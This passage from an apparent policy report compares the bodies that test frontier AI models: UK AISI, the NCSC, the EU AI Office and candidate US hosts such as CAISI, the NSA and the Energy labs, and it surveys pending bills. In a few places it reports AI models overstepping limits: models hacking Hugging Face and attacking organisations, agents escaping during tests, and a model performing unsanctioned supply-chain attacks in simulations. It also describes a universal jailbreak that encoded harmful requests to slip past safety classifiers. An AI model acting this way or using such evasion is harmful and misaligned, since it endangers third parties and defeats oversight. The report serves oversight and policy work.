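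AISI promises recruits "ample compute", and the government gave it priority access to a network of national supercomputers when Sunak founded it. Computing power affects test results because a model may get further in an attack if it can use more tokens. In July 2026, AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported.

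### Close to the prime minister, dependent on the companies

Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026, when she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course" in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The prime minister's office still has links to AISI through Burnham's new AI Taskforce, which works on strategy from that office. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that the taskforce's head is Ollie Ilott, who used to direct AISI.

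On November 29, AISI's two directors wrote directly to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day, Burnham warned that AI could outpace human control and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The timing suggests that AISI has the prime minister's attention, although he may have held his views before the letter.

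AISI can't demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone, and The New York Times reported that companies don't tell its researchers how they train their models. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

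Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from AISI. OpenAI had not cut off access completely. Three days after Kelly's article, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reported tests it had run on the OpenAI model before its public release. Still, an institute that relies on companies' goodwill can lose access to a model at any time. In a letter from early September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

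### Two evaluations that changed safeguards

In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave the testers unpublished details of how the safeguards worked and versions of its models with some safeguards switched off. That September OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses, covering ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI fixed engineering faults, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers, the separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content.

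Anthropic gave a similar account the same month. Testers from AISI and CAISI had attacked the classifiers protecting its Claude models and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on many different requests. The method encoded harmful messages so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, because patching one example would have left similar ones possible. It credited the two institutes together, so AISI's share of the work is unclear.

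Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking responsive, and neither includes the attacks' success rates before and after the changes. But they describe specific repairs, which is better evidence than a general statement that testing helps. The repairs didn't end the problem. By May 2026 AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, and Davies's team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

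AISI's effect on government decisions is harder to trace, partly because it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

### A cyber centre inside GCHQ

Before 2016 a British company under cyberattack could reasonably wonder which part of government to call. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened that October, brought together four bodies:

- CESG, the part of GCHQ that protected government information
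- CERT-UK, the national team for responding to incidents
- the Centre for Cyber Assessment, which assessed threats for officials
- the cyber work of the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which advised the operators of essential services and answered to MI5, the domestic intelligence agency.

CESG already belonged to GCHQ, so many of the experts kept the same employer. This probably spared Britain some of the losses that the Department of Homeland Security suffered in 2003.

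The NCSC has its own chief executive, London headquarters and public name, but it is legally part of GCHQ. GCHQ therefore has the same conflict as the NSA: it wants to repair dangerous software flaws but also to exploit some of them. In November 2018 it published its procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, review each new flaw, starting from the assumption that GCHQ will tell the software's maker. If someone wants to keep the flaw secret, a board weighs its intelligence value against the danger to British users. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the process, which gives the defenders a strong position, but outsiders can't check individual decisions.

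There is some evidence that companies trust the centre. In 2019 Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that could have let an attack spread between computers by itself. Companies also lend staff to the centre part-time through the Industry 100 scheme. Many victims call the NCSC for help, and it handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025. To encourage victims to call, it promises not to share what they tell it in confidence with the data-protection regulator without their consent.

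The incident count is weaker evidence of trust than it looks. It rises when there are more attacks, even if trust hasn't changed, and a company in a crisis may call anybody who can help. Companies that distrust the NCSC would mostly be missing from its figures.

The NCSC has influenced at least one major decision. In January 2020 ministers allowed the Chinese company Huawei a limited role in Britain's 5G networks. That May, new American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risks of the company's future equipment. In July ministers banned new purchases. The American government and many Conservative MPs also wanted a ban, so the technical advice may not have been decisive.

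The NCSC works with AISI's cyber team on AI. AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC can use the results in its advice to defenders.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office in January 2024, according to the OECD. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent agency. The Commission lists units in the office for AI innovation, excellence in AI and robotics, regulation, and safety, so the same office promotes European AI and enforces rules on the companies that sell AI in Europe.

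Its strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Most obligations for new models began in August 2025, but the office couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission's powers now go well beyond AISI's:

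1. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information.
2. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access through an interface or to the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

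A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The members began two-year terms in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. If the panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation.

### The first use of the powers

The Commission's first inquiries concern the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU.

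*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said on the record that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But it also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The Commission has little power over a dangerous test of an unreleased model if the exemption takes priority, but if the duty to assess risks does, the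 companies may have broken the law before releasing the models. No court has decided this yet.

### Does the office have enough staff?

The size of the AI Office depends on which staff are included. According to Agence Europe, the Commission said in spring 2026 that 40 of about 140 employees worked on AI safety. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit responsible for the most advanced models at 36 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined total of 71 for that unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

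Those hires would bring the two units to about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. AISI offers a rough check on that estimate, since it has more than 100 technical staff and doesn't have to write legal decisions or defend fines in court.

The office's present staff can probably handle document requests and a couple of investigations, but they couldn't regularly test every leading model, as AISI tries to do. Outside contractors can fill part of the gap, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. It would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a contractor's test was poor.

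The office has attracted some strong researchers, but recruitment may be slow, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes persistent difficulties. EU staff must normally be citizens of a member state, so the office usually can't hire the British and American specialists who work at AISI.

### The six tests

| Test | AISI | NCSC | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Strong, though many may not stay long | Strong in cyber defence | Some strong researchers, but too few |
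| Access to models | Often early, always voluntary | No legal right; works with AISI | Legal right since August 2026, hardly used |
| Freedom from conflicting goals | Its department also promotes AI use in government | Its parent agency also exploits software flaws | The office also promotes European AI |
| Influence on decisions | Direct contact with the prime minister | Advice preceded the Huawei ban | The Commission itself can act on findings |
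| Secrets and public information | Publishes some tests, shares others privately | Public advice backed by secret intelligence | Must protect trade secrets; no record yet of publishing tests |
| Durability | No statute of its own | No statute of its own, but GCHQ has one | Duties and powers set in EU law |

AISI has the best record of testing. On December 1 it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which used a new simulated network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's older network, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for attackers, but both models still broke in when their cyber safeguards were switched off. AISI built this harder test within months of the older one becoming too easy, and OpenAI had released one of the tested models only in mid-November.

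The EU has the strongest legal basis, but that doesn't give it people to test models. All three have conflicting goals. AISI's conflict predates its move to the Cabinet Office, because DSIT both housed the institute and encouraged public bodies to adopt AI. The Cabinet Office took over both jobs. They conflict because a finding that a model is unsafe could embarrass officials who have just bought it.

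### What may not transfer to the United States

A British prime minister can reorganise departments without a vote in Parliament, and usually has a majority there to approve the money. Burnham could therefore move AISI within days of taking office. A US president has less freedom, because Congress writes many agencies' duties into law and controls their budgets separately.

The British system is quick but can be disruptive. The Institute for Government warned that breaking up departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and it saw little reason to dismantle DSIT. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had no new home (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). It is too early to know how many testers AISI will lose because of the move.

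AISI has nevertheless survived two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. This is easier in Britain because most officials around the prime minister are permanent civil servants who stay after an election, whereas many White House staff leave with the president. If CAISI moved into the White House to be as close to power as AISI is, it would be more vulnerable to changes of administration than AISI has been.

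Copying AISI's salaries wouldn't solve the American hiring problem either. A salary of £145,000 is about $195,000, close to the ceiling of the US government's general pay scale. AISI hires mainly in London, while an American institute has to compete with AI companies in San Francisco. Copying the allowance might still be useful, since it lets AISI pay a young specialist well without promoting them to a senior management grade.

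Where the developers are based matters more. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so Britain has little to bargain with if they refuse access to their models. The EU can threaten their sales in a market of about 450 million people. The United States can do far more, as it showed when the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to switch off two models. An American tester would therefore depend less on the developers' goodwill than AISI does. But it would face more pressure over its findings, because a negative report could hurt a company that the president wants to see beat China.

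The NCSC's experience is also hard to transfer to the United States. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, a civilian agency that answers to the foreign secretary, whereas the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Some AI developers have refused military uses of their models, so a company that would call the NCSC about a break-in might not give the Pentagon an unreleased model.

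## Which existing agency should run the tests?

American proposals would house AI tests in one of five places: CAISI inside NIST, CAISI as a separate Commerce office, an intelligence agency, the Energy Department's national laboratories, or a new laboratory that a contractor would run for Commerce. None of them could test a model's skill at hacking, biology and nuclear weapons equally well. The most promising option is for CAISI to lead the tests while the NSA and the national laboratories run the classified parts, but this would need much firmer written terms than the agencies have now.

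The June order doesn't solve this problem, because its classified test measures only hacking ability. A model that hacked poorly but could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus would not qualify as a "covered frontier model", so the government would not ask its developer for 30 days of access under the framework.

### CAISI inside NIST

CAISI has an unusual mix of supporters. In the week of the June order, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making it the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, calls CAISI the government's "densest concentration of AI talent". Egan and colleagues wanted it to lead all agencies on AI risks. OpenAI may support CAISI simply because it prefers a small tester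 without legal powers, but that can't explain the support from the other two.

CAISI also has experience. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet public, according to the Miami Herald. In April it was one of the few agencies, along with the NSA, with access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that CISA, which now helps lead work on the classified test, had no access.

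*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, who thinks civilian, mostly unclassified testing is the way to stop tests from turning into a licensing regime. A company can run a public test itself and dispute a mistaken result. If the test is secret, a cautious company has to submit every model and wait for an answer, which is close to asking for permission.

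The main objection is that Commerce promotes the industry whose models CAISI tests. Suppose CAISI finds that criminals can easily get hacking help from an American model. Publishing the finding would help the model's customers protect themselves. But a European regulator could cite it as a reason to restrict the model, and CAISI is also supposed to resist burdensome foreign rules. Another part of Commerce may also be helping to sell the same model abroad.

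CAISI's defenders can reply that the best-documented pressure on it came from the White House, which could put the same pressure on any agency that housed it. They can also argue that promoting exports depends on honest tests, since foreign buyers have little reason to trust a laboratory that never finds a fault. This second argument is weaker because, although it holds in the long run, a commerce secretary may care more about an export deal this month.

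CAISI's small size is easier to fix. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version with 80 to 150 technical staff, costing $67 million to $155 million a year. The America First Policy Institute suggests $50 million to $100 million. CAISI currently has about $15 million for 30 people, or roughly $500,000 each, including computing. At that rate, the $20 million in the House bill would pay for about 40 people.

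That bill, H.R. 9363, would keep CAISI inside NIST but rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It passed its committee 29 to 0, according to the House Science Committee. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee put off larger changes to CAISI's funding.

### CAISI as a separate Commerce office

CAISI's director reports to the head of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary. According to Transformer, a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would remove a layer by moving CAISI out of NIST, and would authorise $100 million for CAISI. H.R. 9363 calls only for a study of such a move. A separate office could control its own hiring and budget. Its director would also rank closer to the export-control chief, who had a say in the Fable 5 decision, while CAISI's director apparently had little.

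The objection is that CAISI would lose the protection of NIST's reputation for neutral measurement and sit closer to a political appointee who promotes AI exports. Some staff might also leave during the move. Supporters could answer that the testers would keep their employer and could stay in their current offices, so staff losses should be far smaller than when the Agriculture Department moved its researchers to Kansas City.

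The benefit looks small too. CAISI's problem in June was getting heard in the White House, and moving it within Commerce wouldn't fix that. The Federation of American Scientists proposal addresses this problem while leaving CAISI in NIST. By law, the director would become the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the NSC, and could call emergency meetings of senior officials. No law can make a president listen, as the National Cyber Director has discovered, but this one could at least ensure that CAISI's findings reach the White House.

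### The NSA, or a centre under the Director of National Intelligence

The argument for having an intelligence agency run the tests starts with the models' ability to hack. Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, according to The Next Web, and security officials argued that intelligence agencies should examine such models before release. The NSA knows how foreign governments attack networks, so it can judge whether a model's hacking technique would work outside a simulation. Representative Himes made the case forcefully in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

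Himes wanted the NSA to have early access, though, not sole control. Uren (2026), the Lawfare commentator who saw sense in an intelligence centre, also concluded in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* that intelligence agencies shouldn't be solely responsible for model assessment, partly because the NSA doesn't specialise in biological and chemical weapons. Almost nobody disputes that the NSA should see these models, but there is disagreement about whether it should be in charge.

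The NSA also has a more public side than its reputation suggests. According to Horizon, its AI Security Center is part of a branch that works with companies on cyber defence, and the center already helps CAISI with evaluations.

Unlike the NSA, the office of the Director of National Intelligence doesn't break into foreign networks itself, which would be an advantage for a testing centre there. But the office mainly coordinates other agencies, and it would have to hire or borrow testers. In August 2025, then-director Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to cut its staff by more than 40%. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) argues that the office's effectiveness, analytical rigour and political neutrality have all declined. The current director also leads the SI Force, so the same person would supervise the tests and coordinate the policy that the results might call into question.

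### Secrecy and clearances

A classified test has two advantages. Developers can't train a model on questions they never see, and testers can copy a real foreign operation without revealing how the United States learned about it.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Under the June order, agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that companies can't see or contest the test behind the "covered" label. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The label carries no legal penalty, but in June 2026 the government showed it could act against a model it considered dangerous.

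If the NSA ran the tests, it might be unable to show a classified transcript to the engineer who could fix the fault. The America First Policy Institute describes the staff of AI developers as mostly foreign nationals, who generally can't get an American security clearance. The NSA could write an unclassified version, but that version might leave out the details the engineer needed.

The public learns even less. In August, the White House withheld the testing framework's metrics and start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

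### Use a software flaw or disclose it?

If testers let a model attack copies of real software, it may find flaws that nobody knew about. The NSA, like GCHQ, might then want to keep some of them secret for its own use.

The 2017 WannaCry attack showed the danger. It spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly exploited for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its attack tool, and many organisations hadn't installed the patch when the attack came.

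The government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board with members from several departments, including Commerce and Energy. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but the NSA runs the board's secretariat, and outsiders can't check individual decisions.

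AI could find flaws faster than that board can review them. At five minutes per flaw, the board would need about 21 working weeks to review 10,000. Agencies could also send flaws to the Treasury's clearinghouse, but the June order, as printed in the Federal Register, doesn't specify which route applies to a flaw found during a classified test.

Once a developer releases a model that can find a flaw, criminals and foreign governments may find the same flaw within days. The NSA would then gain little by keeping the flaw secret. An agency that wants to keep using a flaw therefore has a reason to want the model's release delayed, and it shouldn't be the only one advising on the timing.

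The simplest remedy is a default rule. When an unreleased model finds a software flaw during a government test, the clearinghouse would send it to the software's maker unless an official outside the NSA signs an exception within a few days. Britain's GCHQ gives its defensive arm a leading role in deciding whether to disclose flaws, but the NSA has no defensive arm that is as separate.

### One head for the NSA and Cyber Command

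The director of the NSA also leads US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations. Each NSA director has held both jobs since the command began work in 2010, and General Joshua Rudd holds them now. By law, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must certify that splitting the posts wouldn't harm Cyber Command before anyone can do so.

Defenders of the arrangement say that the two organisations often depend on the same access to a foreign network. A spy may want to stay in the network quietly while a military commander wants to shut it down, and a single leader can quickly choose between those aims.

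The arrangement is awkward for AI testing because the person who decides which models are "covered" also commands forces that want to use them. Axios reported that Cyber Command was building systems to let its operators switch between models from different suppliers. DiMolfetta reports that the NSA is already using Mythos experimentally to test American defences and to see how well it identifies weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

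The label comes with a request for early access, so the director might have a reason to set the threshold low. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The order also allows agreements with developers to restrict how the government uses their models. When a developer supplies a model for testing, the agreement should forbid its use in intelligence or military operations and let the developer inspect the usage logs.

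### The Energy Department's laboratories

Staff at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, also study chemical and biological threats. According to Horizon, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios named the Energy Department in mid-2025 as one of the places that could run tests of AI models for risks involving weapons of mass destruction. The department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

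Government expertise matters most for nuclear tests. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment someone produces it. A tester without the right clearance can't write the answer key or tell a workable design from a plausible mistake. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, test one of its models in a top-secret setting. The two later built a classifier to detect dangerous nuclear conversations, which Anthropic reported was 96% accurate in early tests.

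Biology is different because much of the dangerous information is already in journals. The hard part is judging whether a model can help someone through the practical problems that defeat beginners, such as a culture that keeps dying. That takes a scientist with laboratory experience, who may work at a university or a health agency. Chemistry probably falls somewhere in between. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a test for judging chemical risks that it developed through a partnership with CAISI. Civilian testers can therefore do at least some of this work.

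Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the laboratories' supercomputers are a weaker reason to choose them than they seem. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips for a testing cluster, while the Energy Department's planned Solstice data centre would have about 100,000. Secure computing is much scarcer. In 2025 the US military's Central Command acquired 28 advanced AI chips for classified work, and an official there knew of nobody in the Defense Department with as much classified AI computing. The laboratories could be most useful for their secure facilities and staff with security clearances.

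The objection to making Energy the lead is that testing commercial models would compete with its existing work. It uses AI for science and weapons research and builds data centres with AI companies. It also had no task in the June order. Supporters can reply that outside contractors run almost all of its laboratories, which already do work for other agencies. But then Commerce could hire the laboratories for biological and nuclear tests without giving Energy the whole programme.

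### A contractor-run laboratory for Commerce

The government already has dozens of federally funded research and development centres. An agency sponsors each centre and sets its goals, while a university, non-profit or company employs the staff. The California Institute of Technology runs one of them, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for NASA. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes such a centre for the Department of Commerce.

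The strongest argument for using a contractor is pay. Most federal salaries stop at $195,200, while new PhDs often earn about twice that at AI companies and senior researchers five times as much or more. A contractor isn't bound by the civil-service pay scale and can hire faster. It could also let researchers publish freely, which already draws some of them from industry to lower-paid university jobs.

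The proposal's budget doesn't quite fit that argument. It compares the full-sized laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored centre with roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. That is only about $186,000 per person, including overheads, which is less than the federal pay ceiling. If each researcher cost $500,000, the same budget would cover 260 people and leave nothing for computers. The proposal's smaller prototype, with dozens of staff and a few tens of millions of dollars a year, is more believable.

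Delay is the main objection. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up. Commerce's only one, a cybersecurity centre that the non-profit MITRE runs for NIST, took 17 months from the first notice to the final contract. In less time than that, AI models went from failing AISI's simulated corporate attack to doing so well on it that it was no longer a useful test. Supporters could answer that Commerce will still need testers in 2028, and that CAISI can carry on in the meantime.

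Commerce must also meet two legal conditions. It has to show that no existing source can meet the need, which is harder to argue when the national laboratories do related work. It must also have enough expertise of its own to judge the contractor, which it would lose if the contractor hired away CAISI's best people.

A contractor would not remove Commerce's conflict of interest either. The Federation of American Scientists wants the new laboratory to support AI exports, help enforce export controls and find security risks, all for the same sponsor.

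### How the hosts compare

| Test | CAISI in NIST | Separate Commerce office | NSA or intelligence centre | Energy laboratories | Contractor-run laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Fair: able, but about 30 people | Fair: same people, with some risk of losses | Strong at the NSA for hacking, weak in biology; a new centre would start with nobody | Strong on weapons, less proven on frontier AI | Good in theory, nobody for about 18 months |
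| Access to models | Good: agreements with five developers | Good, if the agreements carry over | Fair: the order provides a route, but the Pentagon is in dispute with Anthropic | Fair: hosts models, but has no role in the order | Weak until it signs agreements |
| Freedom from conflicting goals | Fair: Commerce promotes AI | Slightly worse: closer to the secretary | Weak: may want to use the models and the flaws | Fair: works with AI companies and uses their models | Fair: serves the same department |
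| Influence on decisions | Weak | Slightly better | Strong on the "covered" label | Uncertain | Weak: reports through Commerce |
| Secrets and public information | Good at publishing when allowed, limited on secrets | The same | Good at secrets, poor at publishing | Good at secrets, fair at publishing | Could do both with a secure site |
| Durability | Weak until Congress acts | Weak until Congress acts | Permanent agency, but a task that rests on an order | Permanent laboratories, but no assigned task | Fair: multi-year contract, yearly funding |

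A permanent agency can still lose its leaders. The NSA's leaders were removed in 2025, in what the Brennan Center described as a politically motivated purge. The agency can also lose access to AI models. The June export order cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5.

### One model, 30 days

Suppose a developer hands over an unreleased model 30 days before it plans to share it with trusted partners. In the second week, the model finds a previously unknown flaw in software that hospitals use for patient records. In the third week, a tester posing as a novice asks why a virus culture keeps dying, and the model gives a confident diagnosis.

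If CAISI runs the tests from inside NIST, its staff and any partners the developer has approved can use the model from the first day. The staff can interpret the hacking result themselves, but they need a virologist to judge whether the diagnosis is correct and goes beyond a textbook. CAISI can call the developer and the hospital software's maker the same afternoon. Its warning to the government has to go through NIST's director and the commerce secretary to reach the White House, and may arrive after the 30 days are over. The public could eventually read the methods and scores if the White House lets CAISI publish them.

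Moving CAISI elsewhere in Commerce would remove one step from that process. The same people would test the same model and would still need a virologist, and the commerce secretary could still stop them from publishing.

If the NSA ran the tests, only cleared staff would see the full results. They might recognise the hospital flaw as one a foreign government already uses, which CAISI probably couldn't do. They would have to decide whether to report the flaw or send it to the review board, and they would need outside help with the virus. The NSA's director could warn senior officials within hours. The agency would tell the developer whatever it considered appropriate, perhaps only that the model is "covered", and the public would probably learn nothing. An intelligence centre under Clayton would have an even shorter route to the president, but it would first have to borrow staff to run the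 tests.

A national laboratory could put the model on a secure computer if the developer agreed to hand over its weights. Its biologists could judge the diagnosis, although growing a culture to check it might take longer than 30 days. The laboratory would report to the Energy Department, which would have to persuade the White House to listen. Somebody would also need to decide in advance whether the laboratory or the department tells the developer. Scientists might publish the method later, without the dangerous details.

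The contractor-run laboratory wouldn't be ready within the 30-day window, because Commerce would need about 18 months to set it up. Once it opened, its staff might include both hackers and virologists, and they could see the model under a confidentiality agreement. They could explain the results to the developer directly, but CAISI would have to check the work and take it to the secretary. Publication would depend on the contract.

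A longer window would make all of these tests easier, but political pressure favors a shorter one. Some industry officials wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying a release.

### A civilian lead with classified partners

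The TRAINS taskforce, which CAISI chairs, already has the right members for joint testing. Its founding participants included the NSA, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in June to let CAISI work with the NSA and publish its research where possible (Budd, 2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match.

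With the invented model, CAISI would get access and be the developer's only contact. The NSA would test the model's hacking ability against classified scenarios, while a laboratory and a health agency examined the virus answer. Each would record its own finding by about day 18, before they compared notes. By day 22 CAISI would tell the developer what needed fixing, using wording the partners had cleared. By day 25 a named White House official would receive one report, with a classified annex, that noted any disagreement. CAISI would publish a short summary when the model came out.

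One objection is that TRAINS has existed since 2024 and didn't give CAISI much influence in June 2026. A taskforce can consist of only a list of names and an occasional meeting. Firm deadlines and a named recipient would help, but only if the White House accepted them. The stronger partner could also take control, as the NSA did under its 1989 memorandum with NIST, so the agreement should let each partner add a dissent to the report but not block it.

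The NSA would keep an important job under this plan. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the NSA's AI Security Center help developers detect threats to the places that store their models' weights. This work would draw on the NSA's knowledge of foreign spies without making the agency responsible for testing the models.

The table gives the likely requirements. The figures for CAISI and the contractor-run laboratory come from the proposals above, and those for the joint arrangement are rough estimates based on them.

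| Arrangement | Staff | Money | Written agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in NIST | 80 to 150 technical staff | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up, including a highly secure computing site | Terms with each developer; use of Energy's classified computers |
| Separate Commerce office | The same, plus its own lawyers, recruiters and buyers | Similar; the draft bill would authorise $100 million | Transfer of developers' agreements; continued help from NIST |
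| NSA or intelligence centre | Biologists, chemists and people to work with companies | No public estimate, and no new money in the order | Limits on using test models; a default rule on flaws; a way to contest the label |
| Energy laboratories | A permanent frontier-AI team | No public estimate; some secure computers already exist | Developers' consent to hold their weights; a clear route to the White House |
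| Contractor-run laboratory | Dozens at first, perhaps hundreds later, plus CAISI staff to supervise | A few tens of millions a year for the prototype; probably well over $130 million at full size | A sponsoring agreement of up to five years; an operator's contract; terms with developers |
| Joint arrangement | About 80 at CAISI, plus a dozen or so named people at each main partner | About $70–100 million a year | One agreement covering access, use, flaws, deadlines, dissent and publication |

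The joint arrangement could begin by borrowing the Department of Energy's classified facilities, without the expensive new computing site. It could run one test a quarter while CAISI hires. But CAISI would have to grow for the arrangement to work properly, because as the lead agency it has to understand its partners' results well enough to challenge them. CAISI would also need permission to publish its summaries by default. If a partner wanted to withhold one, a named official should have to give Congress the reason in writing.

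## Should a new regulator or licensed auditors take over?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Two would leave the testing to private organisations, and the third would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Private auditors could hire testers faster than the civil service can, but the government would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad audit.

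### What the three bills propose

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on November 19 and were still asking for comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which together would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

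Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system under which no company could release an advanced model without approval. Independent verification organisations, which are private auditors licensed or recognised by the government, would examine developers' models or safety practices.

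Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on such auditors. It would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The table compares the three bills with an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or audits | Government evaluators | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Private auditors with a CAISI licence |
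| Who decides | Commerce secretary, with CAISI setting some limits | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | The developer, which may reject its auditor's advice |
| Main power | Block a release or limit the growth of capabilities | Refuse approval for a release | Block a dangerous model | Fine a developer for breaking the rules |
| Who hires and pays the testers | The government | Private employers | Private employers | Private employers |

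Under the SAFE AI Act, most evaluators would be subject to the federal pay ceiling unless the final text made an exception. Private verification organisations could pay as much as their budgets allowed.

Hashim and colleagues think timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. The secretary might therefore be able to halt a model long before there are evaluators who could judge whether the halt was justified.

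None of the bills is likely to pass soon. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress.

### The earlier FRONTIER Act

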